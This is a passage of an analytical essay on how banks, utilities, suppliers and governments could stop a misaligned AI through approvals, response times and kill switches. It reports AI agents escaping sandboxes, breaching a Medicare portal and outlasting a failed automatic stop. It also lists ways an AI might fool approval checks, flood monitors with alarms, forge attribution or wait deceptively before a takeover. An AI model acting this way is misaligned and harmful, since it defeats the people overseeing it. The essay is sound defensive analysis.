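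Few organizations could run by hand for long. In a 2023 SANS survey, 56 percent had a documented and rehearsed plan for running their industrial systems in a reduced or manual mode during a cyberattack. Only 15 percent of respondents in a SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Ukraine's power companies were still under constraints after two months. In the earlier example of an uncooperative data center, officials took seven days just to cut off one AI's electricity. If the plants that AI has attacked can run by hand for only two days, they will be under pressure to reconnect their computers while it is still running.

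The largest gap is in staff. Suppose nine crews can each restore one substation an hour. They could restore 27 substations in three hours, but 270 would take 30 hours. If the remote controls can't be trusted afterward and each of the 270 sites needs one person around the clock, the company has to find more than 1,100 full-time workers. Neighboring utilities can normally lend some, but an AI that can attack one company can attack its neighbors at the same time. According to the Australian guidance, operators in a crisis will compete for the same outside technicians, fuel and chemicals. A utility can train retired employees and office staff to operate breakers, but it has to do so before an attack.

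## Institutions where people must approve

Some chokepoints depend only on a person's decision. A bank has to release a payment before a misaligned AI can spend stolen money, and a supplier has to accept an order before the AI can receive synthetic DNA. The AI can write its request in a second, but it still has to wait for an answer. These chokepoints are weaker than a physical lock because a convincing enough story can persuade a clerk to approve the request.

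### Time, a second channel and judgment

An approval can protect people by taking time, by using a channel the attacker doesn't control, or by having someone with no stake in the request examine it. Most approvals rely mainly on one of these.

| Check | What does most of the work | How an AI might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a large payment | Elapsed time | Send the payment when nobody is watching the account |
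| Call-back on a known number | Second channel | Change the number on file beforehand, or take over the phone |
| Two-person rule | Independent judgment | Tell both people the same convincing story |
| Court order | Independent judgment and elapsed time | Feed false evidence to the officials who apply for it |
| Supplier's check on DNA or chemicals | Independent judgment | Split the order, or find a careless supplier |

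A payment hold works only if someone is likely to notice the payment in time. At the detection rate of 0.2 per day from the earlier example, a 24-hour hold catches 18 percent of thefts. If the bank also texts the account holder, who takes about five hours on average to read the message and object, the same hold catches 99 percent.

In a call-back, the bank clerk should hang up and dial the customer's number from the bank's own records, never a number that came with the request. This works because an AI that can imitate the customer's voice still can't answer the customer's phone without taking over the phone or the line. The call takes two minutes, so it adds almost no delay.

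When a court order is required, a judge must approve an official's use of state power. An AI posing as a detective might persuade a phone company to hand over an engineer's messages, but this is much harder if the company insists on a warrant and confirms it with the court. The same requirement also slows down people trying to stop an AI, as in the example of the uncooperative data center.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. They can also check that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason to want it. Software does the comparison in seconds, so the protection comes from the employee who, after a match, asks the customer to explain the order and phones the laboratory's safety officer. An AI could try to avoid a match by designing a sequence that resembles nothing on the list, or by ordering short fragments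 from several companies and hiring someone to join them. Many dangerous chemical ingredients also have ordinary uses, so chemical suppliers have to judge whether the quantity makes sense for the customer.

An AI can also try another supplier when one refuses, so each additional supplier weakens the defense. If each of 20 suppliers has a 5 percent chance of shipping a dangerous order, an AI that tries them all has a 64 percent chance of getting it. Suppliers can lower that chance by warning one another about orders they have refused.

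### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank, which kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the Fed). The FBI attributes the theft to hackers working for North Korea. *The Lazarus heist*, a BBC account by White and Lee, reports that the hackers got into the bank's network in January 2015 with a fake job application. They then waited a year, apparently to arrange a way to get the money out. In May 2015, accomplices used fake driver's licenses to open four accounts at a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila.

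On the evening of Thursday, February 4, when most staff in Dhaka had gone home for the weekend, the hackers used a bank employee's credentials to send 35 payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for transfers. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the Fed rejected all 35 because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The hackers corrected the format and resent them, and five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically.

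The Fed stopped the other 30, mostly by luck. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, and the Fed screens payments for sanctioned names. The screening led employees to review the orders by hand, and they decided the activity was suspicious. But this check was unreliable, since four of the five orders the Fed had already paid also contained the word Jupiter.

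The Fed sent questions to Dhaka over SWIFT, but the hackers had disabled the printer that would have printed them. Bangladesh Bank's staff discovered the theft on Saturday. They sent three emails to the Fed, then tried phone and fax numbers, but the Fed monitored all of these only on weekdays. Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. The Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the intermediary banks only on Monday evening in New York, four days after the theft began.

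One of the five payments, $20 million for a Sri Lankan charity, failed because the hackers had misspelled "foundation". Fortune (2016) reported that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh Bank about it. The other four payments reached Manila, where much of the money disappeared through casinos.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requested in 35 orders | $951 million |
| Held by the Fed (30 orders) | $850 million |
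| Paid by the Fed but stopped after the spelling mistake | $20 million |
| Paid into the Manila accounts | $81 million |
| Recovered from a casino middleman | About $16 million |

The checks stopped more than 90 percent of the money, but none of them was meant to catch this kind of theft. In a letter quoted in The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, the Fed said its additional processing steps were "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer". The steps were meant to keep the Fed from paying anyone under sanctions. A misaligned AI would probably have done better than the hackers. It would have spelled "foundation" correctly, and it could have quickly checked the branch's address against the public sanctions list.

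Someone who knew the account would have had good reason to be suspicious. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none to an individual. Now 35 had arrived in a few hours, mostly to individuals. But the Fed generally looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment. It made a worse mistake by sending its questions over the channel the orders had come through, because the hackers controlled Bangladesh Bank's end of it.

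A phone call to an official at home in Dhaka would have worked against a more careful attacker too, and it might have saved the $81 million. According to The Daily Star, the thieves didn't receive the money until February 9, five days after the Fed's first questions, although White and Lee describe money moving through the Manila accounts from February 5. Legal procedure then slowed the recovery, because Bangladesh Bank needed a court order to begin reclaiming the money in the Philippines and didn't file its case until late February.

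### The Arup video call

A person approved every payment in the theft from Arup, the British engineering firm, unlike the five payments that the Fed sent without anyone's approval. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen. The employee was suspicious at first, but the message led to a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), as Fortune (2024) reported. Police learned of the theft on January 29, 2024, after the money was gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

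The thieves overcame the employee's initially correct judgment with what looked like a second channel, without having to break into Arup's computer systems. Seeing several familiar faces must have felt like independent confirmation, but one attacker had supplied them all. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with headquarters. Checking before the first transfer would have prevented the whole loss, and checking before the second would have prevented most of it if the transfers were of similar size.

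### Experiments on impersonation and persuasion

People are poor at recognizing good fake videos. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, each labeled 30 videos as real or fake. They recognized 52.6 percent of the recent fakes in the study's own collection, barely better than guessing, compared with 70 to 75 percent of the fakes in two other collections. They also labeled 24 percent of the real videos in the study's collection as fake. People's confidence isn't much of a guide to their accuracy either. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 79 percent of real videos and 72 percent of fakes but were equally confident about both.

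People also struggle to tell real voices from fake ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,768 people who listened to real and fake recordings. The typical participant was right about 67 percent of the time, and people who rated themselves experts in computing reached only 72 percent. Participants recognized real recordings less reliably than most kinds of fake. An approver who relies on listening carefully may therefore reject a genuine call from the chief financial officer.

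AI is also persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 8.2 points more than ordinary people.

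In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

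An institution can impose similar limits. A bank could accept payment requests only on a one-page form and answer each applicant once a day, so that the AI can't overwhelm a clerk with arguments. The AI would still be dangerous, because it would argue about as well as a trained debater. The effects of the conversations faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that would do little to protect a bank, because a thief needs the clerk to agree only until the payment is released.

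Earlier evidence was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing AI-written and human-written messages and found almost no difference in persuasiveness (standardized effect 0.02, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the results varied widely between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models in live conversations, which are closer to what an approver would face.

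Other experiments test situations closer to fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human partner and an AI that posed as human. When the partners then made a request, 46 percent of participants complied with the AI's and 18 percent with the human's. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages and chose to open the link in 36.9 percent of cases. On a 100-point scale of convincingness, the most personalized messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalized.

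How a deceptive message is delivered can matter more than how it is worded. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), deceptive emails succeeded 48.3 percent of the time and deceptive phone calls 6.6 percent. Distrust was the most common reason people gave for refusing the callers.

All this is weak evidence about trained staff who follow a procedure, because most participants were students or online volunteers who had little to lose and no rule to apply. A bank clerk with a call-back rule dials the known number whether or not the caller seems genuine, so the clerk doesn't have to recognize a fake voice. The more relevant danger is that an AI persuades the clerk to skip the call, perhaps by posing as a manager with an urgent deadline. Staff could be more vulnerable to this than volunteers are to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages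 within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and an AI that has read a company's email can imitate those relationships.

### Four approvers in a row

In his AI box experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk one human gatekeeper into releasing it. The "AI" often won, as Otto Barten recalls in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*. The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater would make the AI convince several people instead, for example by requiring several signatures or dividing a secret key so that no employee holds enough of it to act alone. They argue that each extra person makes the AI more likely to fail. Barten considers this a stronger part of their work, but isn't sure that it can make the AI's chance of success "vanishingly small", as their paper puts it.

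The arithmetic supports both sides. If a request fools each approver with probability *p*, independently, it fools all *k* of them with probability *p*^*k*. Over *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*N*.

Suppose each of four approvers is independently fooled by 20 percent of the AI's requests. All four approve only 0.16 percent of them, or one in 625. But an AI that can make 1,000 attempts has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

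The approvers may also share a weakness. If any trick that fools one of them fools all four, the AI has a 20 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt, the same as with a single approver. A much smaller overlap also helps the AI. Suppose one trick in a hundred, such as a message from the real chief executive's hacked account, fools everyone, while the rest fool each approver independently. Even if each approver still falls for 20 percent of tricks overall, the AI's chance per attempt is about seven times as high as with full independence.

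| Chance that all four approve at least once | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers are independent | 0.16% | 1.6% | 80% |
| One trick in a hundred fools everyone | 1.1% | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| Any trick that fools one fools all | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Given these figures, a limit on attempts is essential. The limit has to apply to the act or the account at risk, not to the applicant, because an AI can invent a new applicant for every request. For example, a bank might allow at most ten requests a month to move an account's reserves abroad, no matter who sends them.

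A refusal should also cancel the signatures already collected. If the AI can keep each approval and move on to the next person, it needs about five attempts per approver, or 20 in all. If it has to start over after every refusal, it needs 625 on average.

Approvers shouldn't see one another's decisions before making their own. Suppose four people must all approve a request, and the AI fools each of them 20 percent of the time when they decide independently. Its chance of getting all four approvals is 0.16 percent. If seeing earlier signatures reassures the later approvers, so that the AI fools each of them 60 percent of the time, its chance rises to 4.3 percent.

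Varying the procedures reduces the overlap further. One approver can phone the applicant on a known number, another can compare the request with the account's history, and a third can insist on meeting someone in person. A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker pass the account-history check. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, anyone who checked that history would have had good reason to hold the five payments that went through.

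Alarms after failed attempts may help most. In the independent case, someone refuses 99.84 percent of the AI's attempts, and each refusal is a chance to discover the campaign. Suppose only one refusal in ten leads to a report, and a report freezes all similar requests until investigators find the source. An AI with unlimited attempts then has only about a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding before it triggers a freeze. If half of refusals lead to a report, its chance falls to 0.3 percent. At most institutions, an employee who turns down an odd request probably moves on to the next one. However, an AI could also trigger freezes on purpose, for example to stop a hospital from buying medicine.

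### The cost of asking people

Four careful approvers will also turn away many honest people. Suppose each watched a video of the applicant, did as well as the *DF26* volunteers, and made mistakes independently of the others. All four would accept about 5 percent of the fakes, but 67 percent of the genuine applicants would be rejected by at least one approver. This is another reason to prefer a call-back to a judgment about someone's face.

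Institutions drop even easy checks once the memory of an attack fades. After the theft, the Fed paid Bangladesh Bank's orders only after phoning one of two or three officials in Dhaka and recognizing the voice from a sample. By August 2016, six months after the theft, the two banks had agreed to withdraw the extra security, according to Fortune's *NY Fed and Bangladesh's Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). Its sources said the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine transfers. At Bangladesh Bank's usual rate of orders, the Fed would have made fewer than two calls per working day. That seems like little work after a loss of $81 million, although the Fed has about 250 such account holders and would have needed far more staff to phone them all.

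Fatigue is harder to fix. Das and Spicer found that about ten Fed employees processed these payment orders and might review hundreds a day by hand. If one request in 10,000 is a forgery, a clerk who reviews 100 a day will see one about every five months. Nearly every approval turns out to be right, so clerks can easily stop checking carefully. A manager can counter this by planting fake requests and telling clerks afterward which ones they missed. If one request in 50 is a plant, each clerk gets two tests a day and has about 2 percent more work.

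Such feedback matters even more when approvers ask an AI for advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some participants had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had an AI that always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong AI 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-right AI persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong AI 48 percent. In the one experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants also trusted the AI advisers more.

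Approvers usually work without such feedback, because a successful fraud may not come to light for months. Sharing an AI assistant can also make their decisions less independent. Suppose all four approvers ask the same assistant whether a request looks genuine, and the misaligned AI has taken over that assistant. If bad advice persuades each approver 48 percent of the time, as in the experiment, the AI's chance of winning all four approvals in a single attempt is 5 percent if they respond independently and 48 percent if they all respond alike. Replacing some of the approvers with copies of the assistant would increase the risk. At least one approver should therefore check the original documents and decide without advice from any AI.

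## How long people take to detect, decide and act

The response time, which has to be shorter than the AI's remaining delay, has five parts. People have to notice the alarm, identify its source, find someone with the authority to act, decide, and carry out the order. If they do these things one after another,

response time = noticing + identifying + finding authority + deciding + carrying out.

The worked example with the 14-day chip delivery shows what a slow response costs.

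| Response time | Chance that the fast attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.1% |
| 2.5 hours | 6.2% |
| 4 days | 13.5% |
| 9 days | 37% |
| More than 14 days | 100% |

An hour or two makes almost no difference against a delay this long, but cutting the response time from nine days to four lowers the AI's chance of success by nearly two-thirds. Even a one-hour response is too slow to stop a file transfer that takes 17 minutes. The 2.5 hours and nine days in the table come from 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

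### Two and a half hours inside one company

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment where it was working, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so employees shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

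Conditions were close to ideal, because OpenAI owned the agent and the monitoring, and its staff didn't need a court order or anyone else's permission. Detection took three minutes, so nearly all of the delay came afterward. In two and a half hours, an AI with a terabyte of files could send nine copies of itself over the fast link in the earlier transfer example, or about 1 percent of one copy over the throttled link.

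A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a stricter timetable. Its new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff would then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm was false, or the company would halt the process, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports. The September run continued after its alert for five times as long as this rule would have allowed.

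The best thing about the rule is that a model stops unless staff can show that the alarm was false, so they don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it.

OpenAI has also made the last step much faster. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every research job running a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output also stops. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives the same 35-second figure. EconoTimes adds that the company's monitoring now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

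When staff use the full half hour to check an alarm, a 35-second stop is fast enough, because cutting it to five seconds would shorten the total response by less than 2 percent. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it can't stop a copy that has reached somebody else's servers.

### Three months to reach a prime minister

The response is much slower when the people who notice a problem and the people it affects work for different organizations. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after failing to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

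| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of old runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
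| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI knew by August 12 at the latest, and the news took at least 38 more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI told no one in Australia for at least the first 29 of those days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has said that it wanted to finish investigating and explain everything at once, and that it should have shared what it knew sooner. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that the wait angered the government.

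Services Australia then added delays of its own. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, so the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff didn't start testing whether the vulnerability was real until after the weekend. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22, although the email had offered a briefing.

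The agent's intrusion ended long before anyone discovered it, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Officials would surely have moved faster against an AI that was still inside the portal, but only once they knew about it. A company that waits for a complete account before warning anyone will warn them late. In September OpenAI began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). On the Australian side, a phone line staffed at night would help officials receive warnings sooner.

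The 54 days before August 12 are a separate problem, because no alarm had gone off. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that spent days hacking a company, reportedly without OpenAI noticing for a week. If an AI can finish its slow step before anyone notices, the speed of the response no longer matters.

### Not knowing who did it

In the Medicare case, the agent's developer identified it. Officials facing a live attack may have to work out for themselves whether it comes from a foreign government, criminals or an AI that nobody controls. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how people handle this uncertainty.

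The researchers ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former top-level officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were mostly analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

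The game began after a massive cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, without communicating with anyone.

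Attribution divided the participants because each suspect called for a different response, and some responses ruled out others. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and keep the AI from spreading, but a government could hardly get that help while mobilizing against China.

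Perhaps the most worrying possibility the exercise raises is that a misaligned AI could leave convincing evidence that Beijing was behind its attack. The AI then wouldn't have to hide the attack, and the two governments best placed to stop it might spend the critical week preparing to fight each other.

Participants did find some "no-regret" options, meaning actions worth taking whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centers that might be compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials can take these actions while investigators are still working. Suppose identifying the attacker takes seven days and the rest of the response takes one. In the worked example, waiting for the identification gives the AI a 30 percent chance of success. If a no-regret action blocks the chip delivery, the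 response takes one day and the AI's chance falls to about 7 percent.

But participants in every run doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to turn off only those. When they tried to list what to unplug, they fell back on the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case an attacker had already compromised the software. Participants in one run also pointed out that the AI might control the phone and computer networks they would use to coordinate.

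The exercise can't show how quickly officials would decide in a real crisis, because its designers fixed the length of each session and revealed the culprit halfway through. It is better evidence of what officials would lack. Participants disagreed over attribution in all four runs, including one with only current and former officials and one in which nine of the 12 were junior analysts.

### Who may order a stop

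Once officials know that an AI is responsible, they need to find the right switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University published in November 2026, point out that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from a user's account to a single chip or a whole data center. Each switch has an owner who can operate it, and that owner may not be the company that built the AI. Before issuing an order, officials need to know:

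- where the incident is coming from
- which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption
- who controls the means of taking that action, and how to reach them
- how to check that it worked.

Blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader shutdowns at once, by owners who have never worked together. The same order can therefore take seconds or days, depending on how many people have to carry it out. Keeping an up-to-date list of these owners would take little effort and save time.

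The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House in July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems each developed with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down.

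The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that, outside of testing, an AI had done at least one of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend
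- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have to preserve the model's files, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is about two weeks of AI revenue.

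The bill is right to allow orders based on concealment or unintended goals, because officials then don't have to wait for people to die. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and by then the AI in the worked example would have received its chips. The exception for testing could also lead to disputes over whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test, which is how several of the 2026 incidents began. And the bill wouldn't cover the mid-sized firm in the Brown University paper's example, which licensed and adapted someone else's model, unless the firm earned $500 million a year from AI.

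Republican senator John Kennedy has proposed a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, that would leave the companies in control of the kill switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September, Stan reports. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks are sensible, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing, and asked a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes. Such an order might prevent later escapes, but it would come much too late to stop an agent that had already escaped.

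Officials who try to cut the power also face the gaps in electricity law. Whichever route they choose, a copy of the AI may be running on hardware that the company receiving the order doesn't control.

### The risks of abuse and error

A government that can switch off an AI company can also threaten to do so for political reasons. The House bill's wording makes this a serious concern, because an agent that pursues an unintended goal in some trivial way might qualify for a shutdown order. Participants in two of the RAND runs raised civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many products.

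The bill includes some protection. Any action must be proportionate, the Secretary must report each order to Congress, and the company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal. If the company takes the full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary takes the full five days to reply, its service could be down for a week before it gets an answer. Silence from the Secretary counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. A better design might let officials order a stop immediately, but the order would expire after three days unless a judge extended it. That would keep the initial response fast and make a long political shutdown much harder.

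Leaving the switch with companies avoids that kind of abuse, but it gives the decision to the people who lose revenue when the service stops. They may also be the last to admit that their monitoring has failed.

Mistakes are likely even when everyone acts in good faith. Officials might shut down the wrong system, or a hospital might lose a tool it needs because of an agent running elsewhere in the same data center. Narrower actions reduce the damage, and the House bill lists several for regulators to consider, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. A misaligned AI might also forge a shutdown order to disable a defensive system, so the company should confirm any order by calling a known number, as a bank should with a large payment.

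Some experts doubt that a kill switch would be enough, because large models run across many data centers designed to have no single point of failure. This is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch alone, but not much of a reason to go without one, because a quick shutdown can still stop an AI that hasn't spread yet.

### Why people hesitate

Suppose that stopping an AI service for a day costs its users $50 million, and that leaving a misaligned AI running would cost $5 billion. If *p* is the probability that the AI is misaligned and a stop would prevent the whole loss, stopping it is the better choice when

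*p* × $5 billion > $50 million,

or when *p* is above 1 percent. (These numbers are invented.) But at a probability just above 1 percent, almost 99 of every 100 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. The official who ordered them would have to explain each one to angry users, and nobody would see the disaster that the remaining shutdown prevented. Even a sensible official will be tempted to wait for stronger evidence.

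Early evidence is usually ambiguous, because a strange network connection could come from a bug, a careless employee or an escape attempt. The AI can keep it ambiguous by making each suspicious act look like an ordinary error. It can also make a shutdown more disruptive by making people depend on it. If it does a hospital's scheduling well for six months before it does anything wrong, the hospital's managers will sincerely argue against shutting it down.

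Uncertainty doesn't always cause delay, though. Participants in the RAND exercise became more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action when they feared further attacks. An AI that wants people to do nothing therefore has reason to avoid frightening them. If it can't, it may prefer to frighten them into attacking someone else.

Companies do sometimes pause AI development or hold back a model. OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but none cut off a service that hospitals or banks were already using. Companies are likely to hesitate much more over a shutdown that would.

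A short, reversible pause makes the choice easier. In the example above, an hour's pause costs about $2 million instead of $50 million. If an hour is long enough to find out whether the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile even when the chance that it is real is only 0.04 percent.

### Drills and limits set in advance

People can also do much of the deciding before the emergency. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. By July 2026, some experts thought OpenAI's models might already have reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026). For cyberattacks, the critical level includes planning and carrying out, without human guidance, an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target. People can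 argue for weeks about whether an attack was entirely new or a target well defended. OpenAI also sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and decides when the safeguards are good enough to resume development.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much harder to dispute, because staff only have to look at a clock. It also works better if an AI tries to overwhelm them with alarms. Suppose six people each need 20 minutes to check an alarm, so together they can check about nine in half an hour. If an AI sets off 40 alarms at once, the dangerous job will probably be among the 31 that nobody has reached. It will keep running if unchecked jobs continue by default, whereas a rule that stops unchecked jobs by default will stop all 31. The AI can still disrupt a lot of legitimate research this way, and it may be doing so to get managers to relax the rule, which they may do after a few weeks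 of disruption.

An AI can stay just below a limit it has learned, so staff also need permission to stop a job early on suspicion. Managers shouldn't punish them when a reasonable stop turns out to be a false alarm.

Drills show whether the response works. An organizer can plant a realistic alarm late on a Friday night and time each part of the response, including reaching someone with the authority to act. Such a test at Services Australia would probably have revealed that the inbox was checked once a day, and a full test at OpenAI might have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work. The drill should continue until the model's output has stopped, because getting people to agree to a shutdown doesn't test whether the shutdown works.

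RAND's researchers plan further runs in which participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may critique prewritten response plans. That should show whether better attribution or better planning helps more. The next runs should also measure how long participants take to decide when nobody tells them halfway through who the attacker is.

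## An AI that waits until it no longer needs people

Chokepoints work against an AI that attacks while it still needs fuel deliveries, new chips or a clerk's approval. A patient AI could wait until it needs none of them. The objection runs as follows:

1. The AI understands that people can stop it at the slow steps.
2. Waiting costs it little.
3. People will remove the slow steps themselves by automating the work.
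4. The AI therefore behaves well until the slow steps are gone, and attacks only then.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an AI that waits in this way. By December 2027 an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It spends 2028 winning officials' trust and directing the construction of robot factories, and its successor kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. A delay of a few years matters little to an AI that plans to colonize space. Agent-5 is far beyond moderately superhuman by then, but a human-level AI could reason the same way.

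### The people who keep AI running

In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. These people mine quartz, run power plants, service chip-making machines and replace failed servers, many of them at scattered sites. Lee points out that if AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the work that machines can't. Much of what these workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks.

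The research group AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would also doom itself. AI chips last about five to seven years, and nobody would be left to make new ones or repair the grid. The AI might be able to learn these jobs, but it couldn't be sure without practicing them. People would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than an AI lying about its goals.

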